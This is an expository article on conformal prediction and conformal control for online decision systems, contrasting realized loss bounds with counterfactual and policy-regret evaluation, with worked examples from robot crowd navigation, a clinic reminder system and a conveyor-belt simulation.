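# Realized and counterfactual risk in online guarantees for decision-making systems

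## Loss that was incurred and loss that would have been

Many automated systems make the same type of decision repeatedly and receive the outcome of each one before making the next. For example, a robot picks a path through a crowd, a website picks an item to recommend at each visit, and a bank's software approves or refuses loan applications. Statisticians call this the online setting, where "online" means one at a time and in order. Over the past few years, they have developed methods that adjust such a system while it runs and guarantee that its average loss over the run stays near a target the operator chose beforehand, whatever data arrive. The guarantee covers the losses that the system actually incurred. People who run these systems or live with their decisions usually also want to know whether a different system, or no system at all, would have done better, which is a question about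 cause and effect.

### One round, and a run of rounds

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a round in a way that fits most of this field. At time $t$ the system observes an input $x_t$ and takes a decision $u_t$. The outcome $y_t$ arrives after the decision, and a loss function turns the two into a number $\ell_t$ between 0 (nothing went wrong) and 1 (the worst case). This scale is a convention, since any bounded loss can be rescaled to fit it.

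Suppose a clinic has a roster of patients who come back every month. For each appointment, its software uses the patient's record to decide whether a clerk should phone with a reminder. The loss is then 1 if the patient misses the appointment and 0 if the patient keeps it, and it might be 0.5 if the patient arrives too late for half the consultation.

A policy is a rule that turns what the system has observed so far into its next decision. "Phone everyone" is a policy, and so is a complicated rule that revises itself every week. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of observations, decisions and outcomes. The realized loss is the loss of the decisions actually taken along that trajectory, and over $T$ rounds its average is

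$$\hat R_T = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_T}{T}.$$

If patients miss 100 of 1,000 appointments, the average realized loss is 0.1, which we can calculate without a theory of causation. A long-run loss bound guarantees that this average stays below a target plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

The clinic is also a reactive environment, meaning that its later data depend on the system's earlier decisions. For example, patients who always get a call may stop keeping a diary. The usual contrast is weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so anyone with the rainfall record can later score a rival forecaster on the same days. The clinic's log can't be used to score a rival system in this way, because the phone calls affected the attendance it records.

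### Potential outcomes

The standard remedy is to define an outcome for every possible action, including those not taken. Each appointment has one outcome if the clerk phones and another if the clerk doesn't. These are called potential outcomes, and only the one for the chosen action is observed.

Building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin, Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect of a treatment $t$, relative to a control $c$, on a single unit $u$ as the difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. He called the impossibility of observing both values on the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends the year in a new arithmetic program has no test score from spending that same year in the standard one. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure of what would have happened otherwise, but only by assuming that the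 light would have stayed as it was. That assumption would be much less plausible if the bulb had been flickering on its own all evening.

Holland saw two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that a unit behaves the same way at different times, which is often sensible but never fully testable. Or a statistician can estimate the average effect over a population, instead of the effect on a single unit, by treating some units, leaving others untreated and comparing the two groups' mean outcomes. Experimenters assign units to the groups at random because the method of assignment matters a great deal.

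*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) uses the same notation for a decision-maker with a finite list of actions, such as a physician choosing among treatments. Each action $a$ has a potential outcome $Y(a)$, and the realized outcome of taking action $A$ is $Y(A)$. Ordinary prediction is the special case in which $Y(a)$ is the same for every $a$, as with the rain.

### Three claims about what would have happened

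Counterfactual risk is the loss that would have occurred under a different policy or without the system, taking into account how later data would have changed. People who talk loosely about "what would have happened otherwise" conflate three claims, some much harder to establish than others.

The easiest counterfactual claim concerns a single round. It states the loss that another action would incur now, with the past held fixed. Suppose a clinic has phoned every patient for a year, and 10% miss their appointments. This week it flips a coin for each appointment and skips the call on tails, and 40% of the patients who aren't called miss theirs. For the roster as it stands today, calling prevents 30 missed appointments per hundred.

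A whole-run claim concerns the average loss another policy would have had if it had been used from the start. If the clinic had never phoned anyone, its patients would have kept their own diaries, and perhaps only 20% would have missed their appointments. On that comparison, the calls prevent 10 missed appointments in a hundred, not 30. Both figures are correct, but the clinic can't estimate the 20% from this week's coin flips, because every patient in the experiment has already had a year of reminders. It would need a second group of patients it had never phoned, or a model of how habits form that it had good reason to trust. Researchers score systems in both ways. Regret adds up one-round comparisons on the history the system produced, while policy regret compares against the history the alternative would have produced.

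Even an ideal experiment may not show whether a particular patient would have fared better had the clinic acted differently. Suppose the clinic runs such an experiment, with two rosters from the start, and finds that patients miss 10% of appointments with calls and 20% without. The calls may prevent 10 missed appointments in every hundred and cause none, or they may prevent all 20 and irritate 10 other patients, who would have come, into staying away. Both possibilities produce the same results on the two rosters, and more data of the same type will not distinguish them, because no patient is ever on both rosters.

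### The ladder of causation

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, widely known as the ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association. For example, sales data are enough to establish that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second rung is intervention, such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price. An experiment can settle that, but old sales figures alone can't, since customers may respond differently from how they did when prices rose before. The top rung is individual counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache. Information from a higher rung can be used to answer questions on lower ones, but not the reverse. As Pearl notes, an experimenter cannot re-run a trial on the patients who took the drug to see how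 they would have done without it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung leave questions on the rungs above it undetermined.

In their worked example, the three rungs give three different impressions of one drug. A quarter of the patients in an invented population are naturally resistant to a disease. Physicians mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, and in this population only resistant people have hypertension. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't, so by association the drug looks excellent. Yet 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everyone, and 40% would if nobody got it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. On the top rung, the drug would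 have saved only about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died, and it would have killed roughly nine in ten of those who went untreated and lived.

In the same model, about 44% of all patients survive under the physicians' actual prescribing, more than under either blanket policy. A drug that does harm on average can therefore be part of a policy that does good, so an evaluation of a deployed system has to make clear whether it measures the effect of the drug or of the policy. Bareinboim and colleagues could compute all of these figures because they specified the causal mechanism themselves, whereas a hospital has only its records.

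The one-round and whole-run claims belong on the intervention rung, and the individual claim belongs on the top one. Pearl reserves "counterfactual" for the top rung, while writers on online decisions use the word for any outcome of an action not taken, even when they only want an average that a randomized experiment could estimate. The philosopher Tim Maudlin also disputes the boundary between the rungs, objecting that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this criticism.

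### Prediction sets, and guarantees for every sequence

The online guarantees discussed here grew out of work on prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes issued in advance, such as "this patient will stay between two and five days". Coverage is how often such sets contain the true outcome. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building prediction sets around any model, good or bad. The simplest version scores how badly each past outcome fitted the model's prediction. For a coverage target of 90%, it then includes every value whose score would not fall among roughly the worst 10% of past scores.

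Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) compare two guarantees in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. One is that if the data points are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the prediction set issued at each step contains the next outcome with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over all the data that might have arrived, so coverage in a particular run can fall below 90%. If the distribution drifts, the guarantee no longer holds.

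The alternative guarantee does not involve probability. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a method that enlarges its prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit. In the version that Gui and colleagues analyze, the set contains every value whose score is at most a threshold. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\eta$, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after a miss and falls by $\eta\alpha$ after a hit. If scores lie between 0 and $B$ and the threshold starts in that range, the number of misses in $T$ rounds differs from $\alpha T$ by at most $(B+\eta)/\eta$. This bound holds for every possible data sequence, even one that an opponent designed to defeat the method. With $B = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the difference is at most 21 misses, whether there are a thousand rounds or a million. A forecaster who knew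 the true distribution and issued perfect 90% sets would be less regular, with a standard deviation of 300 misses over a million rounds.

This regularity makes individual steps less reliable. The threshold never settles, so the chance of covering the next outcome keeps swinging even when the data are perfectly well behaved. Gui and colleagues show that some of this instability is unavoidable for any method whose long-run miss rate must approach the target faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. In an extreme case, a system that outputs the set of all possible outcomes nine times and then an empty set has 90% coverage on every sequence of ten outcomes, but is useless. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, point out that the adaptive method's long-run bound can hold even when its sets degenerate into these two extremes on a lasting share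 of rounds.

"Every possible sequence" includes sequences that the system's own decisions helped to bring about, so the guarantee still holds in a reactive environment. But it applies to each sequence separately, and comparing two policies involves two sequences, one of which never happened. If the rival policy had the same guarantee, its misses would also have come out near the target on its own sequence, but that doesn't establish which policy would have done better. If the rival had no guarantee, or if there had been no system at all, we couldn't even conclude that the misses would have been near the target.

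Coverage becomes ambiguous when actions change outcomes. Zheng and Jin consider a separate prediction set for each action, and observe that 90% coverage of each action's outcome does not ensure 90% coverage of the outcome that occurs, because the choice of action can depend on the sets. Suppose a physician has two treatments, and each treatment's set is wrong for 10% of patients, with no overlap between the two groups. If the wrong sets are over-optimistic and make their treatments look attractive, the physician may choose the treatment with the wrong set for every patient in both groups. The realized outcome then falls outside its set for 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin therefore define coverage for the action that the sets lead the decision-maker to take.

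### Questions about a system in use

In practice people ask about five things, and they call for different evidence.

- Has the system kept to its loss budget? This concerns realized loss alone. The operator can read the answer off the log, and a long-run loss bound limits in advance how bad it can be.
- Will the next decision be safe? An average over a long run is compatible with a terrible next round, so an answer needs some assumption about that round in particular.
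- Should policy B replace it? This is a whole-run claim that starts at the switch. Policy B would inherit the world that the current system has made: a clinic that stopped phoning tomorrow would begin with patients who had thrown away their diaries.
- Is the world better off than without it? Here the alternative is no system, from the beginning, and someone has to specify what people would have done instead. The clinic's clerks may have phoned the forgetful patients anyway.
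- Whom has it harmed? Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, place harm of this sort on the top rung of the ladder, where data cannot settle it without further assumptions. For the clinic, even the ideal experiment with two rosters leaves the share of patients whom the calls put off anywhere between none and one in ten.

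## What a long-run loss bound proves for a robot in a crowd

A robot crossing a busy square relies on predictions of where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and some of those predictions are wrong. If it stays far from every predicted position, it may never get across, and if it treats every prediction as exact, it will eventually hit someone. Lekeufack and colleagues control this trade-off with a single number, which they adjust after every round according to the loss the robot just incurred. Their theorem bounds the long-run loss, and the proof is only about a page, so we can see exactly which losses enter the bound.

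### The controller

At time $t$ the robot has a family of possible decisions indexed by a number $\lambda$. Low values give cautious decisions and high values give bold ones. The robot takes the decision that belongs to the current value $\lambda_t$, observes where the pedestrians actually went, and computes the loss $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1. Then it updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

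where $\varepsilon$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. A loss above the target makes the robot more cautious, and a loss below it makes the robot bolder. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a harmless round raises $\lambda$ by 0.0025 and a round with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.0475, so one disaster takes 19 harmless rounds to undo. The rule uses no model of how pedestrians behave. Lekeufack and colleagues call it a conformal controller.

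The rule descends from adaptive conformal inference, the method of *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, which adjusts prediction sets instead of decisions. In its original form the method keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, builds each set as if that were the target, and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true target, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. If the working rate drops below zero, the method issues the set of all possible outcomes. That set can't miss, so the rate climbs again. If it rises above one, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore never strays more than $\gamma$ outside the interval from 0 to 1, which limits the surplus or shortfall of misses just as in the threshold version described earlier.

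Gibbs and Candès tried this on the daily volatility of share prices with $\gamma = 0.005$ and a starting rate of 0.1, for which the limit is 181 misses above or below the target. The method did much better in practice. It maintained its coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a fixed rate did not. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) nevertheless calls this long-run guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one.

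No robot action is guaranteed to be safe in the way that a prediction set containing every outcome is guaranteed to include the true one. Even if a robot stands still, people can walk into it. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore have to assume that a sufficiently cautious mode exists.

### The bound and its proof

A family of decisions is called eventually safe if there are a value $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, a loss level $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ and a number of rounds $K$ such that whenever $\lambda$ stays at or below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the pedestrians do. The $K$ rounds allow for inertia, since a moving robot may be unable to change course within one time step. Adaptive conformal inference needs only $K = 1$.

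Suppose the family is eventually safe with $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}} \le \varepsilon$, and that $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_{\text{safe}} - \eta$. Then for every $t \ge K$ the average realized loss satisfies

$$\hat R_t \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

The proof begins with bookkeeping. Write the update down for each round from 1 to $t$ and add up the lines. Every intermediate value of $\lambda$ appears once on each side and cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping, and what remains is

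$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta\,\bigl(t\varepsilon - (\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t)\bigr).$$

Solving for the average loss gives

$$\hat R_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1}}{\eta\, t}.$$

This is an identity and requires no assumption about pedestrians, predictions or the quality of the decisions. It involves only $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_t$, the losses incurred during the run itself. The losses that another planner, or this planner with a different $\lambda$, would have incurred could take any values without changing the derivation.

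The proof still needs a lower bound on $\lambda$, because a very low $\lambda_{t+1}$ would mean a large accumulated loss. The claim is that $\lambda$ never drops below $\lambda_{\text{safe}} - K\eta$. Suppose it does, and let $n$ be the first round in which this happens.

1. Since $\lambda$ moves by at most $\eta$ per round, it must already have been below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ in each of the $K$ rounds before $n$. (The condition on $\lambda_1$ ensures that there were $K$ such rounds.)
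2. By eventual safety, the average loss over those $K$ rounds was at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, and so no higher than the target.
3. The updates over those rounds therefore added up to zero or more, which means $\lambda_n \ge \lambda_{n-K}$.
4. But then $\lambda_{n-K}$ was below the floor too, so $n$ wasn't the first such round, which is a contradiction.

Replacing $\lambda_{t+1}$ with its floor in the identity gives the theorem. For example, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 0$, $\eta = \varepsilon = 0.05$ and $K = 10$, the total loss can exceed $\varepsilon$ times the number of rounds by at most 30. The average loss is then at most 0.08 after 1,000 rounds and 0.053 after 10,000. The theorem bounds the average loss only from above, so the robot may stay well below its target indefinitely. Adaptive conformal inference cannot, because it must miss when its set is empty.

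### The cautious mode as a road not taken

Lekeufack and colleagues introduce eventual safety as a technical condition and do not discuss it in causal terms. But the theorem depends on it, and it is a counterfactual claim about what would happen if the robot turned cautious and stayed cautious for $K$ rounds. If a run never contains such a stretch, its log holds no evidence about whether the cautious mode works, even though the guarantee given before the run assumed that it does. After the run, the operator no longer needs the assumption, because anyone can average the logged losses.

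The proof also assumes more than the definition provides. The definition covers the first $K$ rounds, but the proof applies it to any $K$ consecutive rounds, including those that begin after earlier bold decisions have left the robot in the middle of a dense group. The condition must also hold for every possible behavior of the pedestrians. A slow robot can't avoid someone who chases it, however cautious it is, so for a crowd "whatever data arrive" has to be restricted to exclude some pedestrian behavior. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision function need not exist in general and that establishing one takes knowledge of the particular domain.

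The theorem assumes that the cautious mode keeps the average loss at or below $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ over any $K$ rounds, so a robot that had stayed cautious from the start would also have met the target in the long run. The theorem therefore can't show that adjusting $\lambda$ made the robot safer than permanent caution would have. The reason to adjust $\lambda$ is that a permanently cautious robot gets little done, but the theorem doesn't cover how much the robot gets done. Neither the theorem nor its assumption implies anything about any other policy, such as using a rival planner or keeping the robot out of the square.

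Some later work derives this assumption from other conditions. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, use a control barrier function, which constrains the robot's motion at each instant to keep it away from pedestrians. Their $\lambda$ sets how tight the constraint is. Their loss measures how much looser the constraint based on predictions was than the one based on the pedestrians' true paths would have been. They prove that a low enough $\lambda$ brings this loss below any chosen level immediately, so $K = 1$. They assume that the prediction errors are bounded and that the robot always has at least one motion that satisfies the tightened constraints. The second assumption failed in one of their tests when they used larger step sizes.

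*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* leaves the fallback's safety open, which is perhaps more candid.

The controller in that 2026 paper follows an ordinary task policy until a learned estimate of safety falls below an adaptive threshold, then switches to a backup policy. The theorem bounds how often the estimate is wrong in the long run. It does not guarantee that the backup is safe, and because the learned estimate is only approximate, a robot that switches in time can still fail.

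An operator could test the cautious mode by switching the robot to it at randomly chosen moments and recording the loss over the next $K$ rounds. This would estimate how well the mode works on average in crowds like those in the test, but it couldn't establish the worst-case guarantee that the proof uses.

### The crowd experiment

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of a university campus. In every run the robot had the same start and goal, and it received imperfect predictions of the pedestrians' movements. At each step it chose the path with the lowest score, which combined distance to the goal with a penalty for coming close to the nearest predicted pedestrian. The controller adjusted the weight of that penalty. Lekeufack and colleagues reversed the sign of $\lambda$ for this test, so a larger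 value meant more caution. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 meters.

They compared it with three alternatives. An aggressive planner gave the penalty no weight, and a conservative one gave it a fixed, heavy weight. The third used adaptive conformal inference to draw prediction sets around the pedestrians, then planned a path around the sets.

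| Planner | Reached goal | Time (s) | Collided | Minimum distance (m) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | yes | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| Prediction sets, step size 0 | yes | 27.2 | yes | 0.08 | 5.20 |
| Prediction sets, step size 0.01 | yes | 26.7 | yes | 0.80 | 4.58 |
| Prediction sets, step size 0.1 | yes | 24.7 | yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller, $\eta = 50$ | yes | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
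| Conformal controller, $\eta = 100$ | yes | 17.4 | no | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller, $\eta = 500$ | yes | 17.3 | no | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller, $\eta = 1000$ | yes | 16.2 | no | 1.27 | 3.60 |
| Conservative | no | never | no | 2.27 | 6.29 |

At the three larger step sizes, the conformal controller was the only planner that both reached the goal and avoided everyone. At $\eta = 50$, it adapted too slowly and collided. This is a good result for the method, but it comes from one video with one run per setting.

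However, the theorem does little to explain it. Every planner in the table kept an average distance of more than 2 meters, even in the five runs that ended in a collision. The aggressive planner, which ignored people, had a higher average distance than any of the four conformal runs. So the quantity the theorem bounds didn't separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The robot seems to have stayed safe because it reacted quickly when someone came near, and how quickly it reacts depends on the step size and the planner.

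We can compare the planners only because they all faced the same pedestrians. Stanford (2016) lists the moving agents in the recordings as pedestrians, bicyclists, skateboarders, cars, buses and golf carts, with no robot among them. Huriot and Sibai, who built on the experiment's code, describe the robot as a virtual one added to the scenes afterwards. The people in the video were filmed years before anyone ran a planner, so the planners' decisions could not affect how they moved. Rerunning the video with another planner therefore shows exactly what loss that planner would have incurred in that recording.

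Real pedestrians react to a robot, and some of the numbers in the table would probably change if the recorded ones had. When the prediction sets grew so large that no path avoided them, the robot stopped, and Lekeufack and colleagues report that pedestrians sometimes ran into it. A person who can see a stationary robot will usually walk around it. The conservative planner got stuck far from its goal, but a real crowd might have opened a gap. People might also have flinched from the conformal controller's late swerves and stepped into someone else's way. We can't tell from the recording whether any of these reactions would have happened.

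### A bounded average and the next step

The average loss can stay low even if it includes a long run of severe losses. In the numerical example above, suppose the first 1,000 rounds pass without any loss. Each raises $\lambda$ by 0.0025, so it climbs from 1 to 3.5, and the update rule as stated puts no upper limit on it. If the crowd then changes and every round brings the maximum loss, $\lambda$ needs 74 rounds to fall back to $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. The theorem's bound still holds through all 74, because the loss-free rounds keep the average low. This might not matter much for a website that recommends films, but the earlier rounds do not protect a pedestrian who meets the robot during those 74.

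Huriot and Sibai's tests show a milder version of this on the same dataset. On one video, a target of 0 gave an average loss of 0.008, but the robot was in collision for 4 frames. With a looser target of 0.2 it had no collision frames, and with 0.4 it had 18, although the average loss almost exactly matched the target each time. On the video that Lekeufack and colleagues used, four adaptive runs with a target of −0.25 had average losses between −0.19 and −0.24 and between 2 and 6 collision frames, compared with 13 for the same planner without adaptation. Adapting seems to have helped, but Huriot and Sibai state that their method doesn't guarantee collision avoidance. Their loss concerns the gap between two constraints. Even a planner that knew every pedestrian's future path had 13 collision frames on the first video, because the robot couldn't follow its planned velocities exactly.

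### Usefulness, and the conveyor belt

Lekeufack and colleagues say that their procedure has no guarantees on utility. The conservative robot met its distance target by a wide margin but never reached its destination. Their second experiment, with a simulated factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, lets us quantify how much utility can be lost in meeting a loss target.

The belt speed $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). In each round the robot attempts a random number of grasps, averaging $10\sqrt{\lambda}$, and each attempt fails with probability $0.2\lambda$. The loss is the share of attempts that fail, and the target is 5%. The controller is not given these formulas. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, it kept the average failure rate within the target and performed as well as an oracle given the right speed. Two standard algorithms that learn by trying different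 speeds exceeded 5%. One of them, designed to maximize successful grasps, made more of them than the controller did.

By the formulas, the robot fails 5% of the time at a speed of 0.25, where it makes about 5 attempts per round and succeeds in 4.75. At full speed it would make 10 attempts and succeed in 8. It would gain about three items per round but have two failed grasps instead of a quarter of one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs the factory, and using the 5% target assumes that this has already been decided.

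This environment has no memory either. The chance of a failed grasp depends only on the current speed, and a stopped belt produces no failures, so the simulation satisfies eventual safety by construction. Anyone who knows the formulas can calculate what would have happened at any other speed. On a real belt, where a dropped item might jam the next three grasps, that calculation would need a model of the jams.

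Their third experiment simulated a stock trader with a limit on the money it could lose in bad trades. The controller respected the limit with good and bad forecasts of returns alike, but with the bad forecasts it did not earn the highest return of the strategies compared. (For cases where a simulator or separate calibration data are available, they also give a batch version, which has to evaluate decisions that nobody took.)

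### Pedestrians who respond

The theorem still holds when the crowd reacts to the robot, provided the cautious mode remains safe under those reactions. This condition is harder to meet than with a recorded crowd. For example, pedestrians who learn that the robot always yields may start to step in front of it.

Methods that calibrate a safety margin in advance have a more immediate problem. An engineer records how people move around the robot, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adds a margin large enough to cover most of the errors. The new margin changes how the robot drives, which changes how people move around it, so the recorded errors no longer describe the errors the robot will make. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this circular dependence between policy and data a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

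Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, respond by repeating the calibration. They start with no margin, run the robot among the other agents and record a batch of encounters. They find the largest prediction error in each encounter and calculate a margin that would cover this error in a chosen share of encounters, such as 85%. Then they move the robot's margin most of the way toward that value, record a new batch under the resulting behavior, and repeat until the margin almost stops changing.

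If the process settles, the margin is the right one for the behavior the robot itself induces. Binny and Dixit prove that it settles at a unique point under the contraction condition $L_{CP} \cdot L_{MPC} < 1$. Here $L_{CP}$ is the most the calibrated margin can change when the distribution of encounters shifts by one unit, and $L_{MPC}$ is the most the distribution can shift when the margin changes by one unit. Under this condition, each round of calibration changes the margin less than the last, and the changes shrink toward zero.

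The condition requires people to respond mildly and smoothly. Binny and Dixit argue that the robot's own plan varies smoothly with its margin if its cost function is well behaved and nothing switches abruptly. But $L_{MPC}$ also includes other people's reactions, which can switch abruptly. Someone who passes on the left when the robot leaves a meter of room may pass on the right when it leaves slightly less.

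The simulations put two or three agents on a circle and sent them roughly toward opposite sides. With two agents, only the robot used a margin, and the permitted rate of missed predictions was 15%. With three, all three used margins and the permitted rate was 10%. For a fair comparison, the method that calibrated once used 1,000 calibration encounters, and the methods that calibrated repeatedly spread the same number over four rounds. An encounter counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no agents collided.

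| Method | Missed predictions, 2 agents | Collisions | Success | Missed predictions, 3 agents | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

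Calibrating once went wrong in opposite directions. With two agents the margin was far too large, and the robot sometimes ended in a deadlock. With three it was far too small, and the predictions missed four times as often as permitted. An engineer with only the original recordings would have had no way to tell which error to expect. Repeating the calibration brought the miss rates close to the permitted level or below it, and retraining the predictor as well gave the best success rates. (The abstract's improvement of "up to 9.6%" is relative: it corresponds to the rise from 88.5% to 97.0%.)

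The intermediate rounds have no such guarantee. In the two-agent runs without retraining, the miss rate rose from 0.2% after the first calibration to 16.6% after the second, above the permitted 15%, and the robot collided in 6.5% of those encounters before the rates improved. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes iterative calibration as establishing convergence to a fixed point, not coverage after each update. Convergence isn't certain either. When Binny and Dixit continued the three-agent version without retraining beyond its stopping point, the margins began to move again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* also updates the policy repeatedly, but adds a robust form of conformal prediction to give a safety guarantee for each episode.

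The simulated agents reacted to whichever planner they met, so each method's results in the second table include the behavior it provoked, which the recorded video couldn't capture. But the agents were planning programs, and Binny and Dixit leave physical robots to future work. To make the same comparison among people, an operator would have to assign planners to days at random. If people's habits carry over from one day to the next, each planner would need its own square.

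## Regret and policy regret when the environment reacts

Two environments can produce the same log even though an alternative policy would have done well in one and badly in the other. We can build an example with the controller from the crowd experiment, which adds $\eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$ to $\lambda$ after each round. The target is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step size is $\eta = 1$ and the starting value is $\lambda_1 = 0.05$. The robot acts boldly when $\lambda$ is above 0 and cautiously otherwise, and a cautious act never causes a loss.

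In environment A, every bold act loses 1. In environment B, a bold act loses 1 only if it comes in the first round or directly after a cautious act. B could be a crowd that makes room for a continuously moving robot but is startled when a waiting robot sets off.

In round 1 the robot acts boldly and loses 1, so $\lambda$ falls to −0.85. Nine cautious rounds then raise $\lambda$ by 0.1 each, returning it to 0.05 for round 11, when the robot acts boldly and loses again. In A it loses because bold acts always lose, and in B because it has just been cautious. The cycle repeats every ten rounds, so after 1,000 rounds both logs contain 100 bold acts, 900 cautious ones and 100 losses, in the same order. The average loss is 0.1, which is below the long-run bound of 0.10105 (with $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 0$ and $K = 1$) in both environments.

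If the robot had acted boldly in every round, it would have lost 1,000 in A and 1 in B. An operator cannot determine from the log whether the robot was in A or B, because the two logs are identical. A and B differ only when the robot acts boldly twice in a row, which it never did.

### Two ways to score an alternative

Let $\ell_t(u_1, \dots, u_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the decisions $u_1, \dots, u_t$, so that it can depend on the whole history. The regret against an alternative that always takes action $b$ is

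$$R_T(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\ell_t(u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, u_t) - \ell_t(u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, b)\bigr].$$

The policy regret is

$$P_T(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\ell_t(u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, u_t) - \ell_t(b, \dots, b)\bigr].$$

The formulas differ only in the history before round $t$, which is the system's own for regret and the alternative's for policy regret. Researchers take expectations if the system chooses at random, and they usually report the result against the best fixed alternative. When past decisions don't affect losses, as in weather forecasting, the two measures are equal.

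For the two environments and the alternative "always bold", they give:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's loss | 100 | 100 |
| Always bold, scored on the controller's history | 1,000 | 900 |
| Always bold, played from the start | 1,000 | 1 |
| Regret | −900 | −800 |
| Policy regret | −900 | +99 |

The figure of 900 comes from checking each round of the log in B. In rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on, the robot had just acted boldly, so acting boldly again would have been harmless. In the other 900 rounds, the robot would have lost 1 by acting boldly.

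A regret of −800 misleadingly suggests that the controller avoided 800 losses. Nearly all the losses assigned to "always bold" come from setting off after a pause, and the controller chose those pauses. A robot that was always bold would have faced that situation only in round 1. The controller's caution made boldness dangerous, and that danger makes the caution look justified when performance is measured by regret.

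Both measures are +100 against "always cautious" in both environments, because cautious actions never incur a loss. If only losses count, "always cautious" is therefore the best fixed policy in A and in B. The comparison with "always bold" matters because a robot usually has to act boldly to get anything done, and in B it could have acted boldly 1,000 times and incurred one loss.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to address this problem, which they thought earlier work had largely overlooked. They point out that ordinary regret describes a situation that can't occur, in which the environment reacts to the player's real decisions while the player secretly makes different ones. An algorithm can also have low regret without learning to choose good actions. Suppose the environment responds to one particular action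 with a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the player does in that round. An algorithm that always chooses this action has a loss of 1 in every round after the first. Any alternative evaluated on the same history has the same loss in those rounds, so the algorithm's regret stops growing.

### An environment that never forgets

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Researchers in this area call the environment an adversary, although it need not be hostile. An adversary is oblivious if it ignores the player's decisions and adaptive if it may react to them.

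Take any player, including one that randomizes, and let $y$ be an action that it chooses in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. Define an environment where every action has zero loss in round 1. From round 2 onward, every action has a loss of 1 if the player's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $p(T-1)$. A policy that always took some other action would have had zero loss, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly in $T$. With two possible actions, we can choose $y$ so that $p$ is at least one half.

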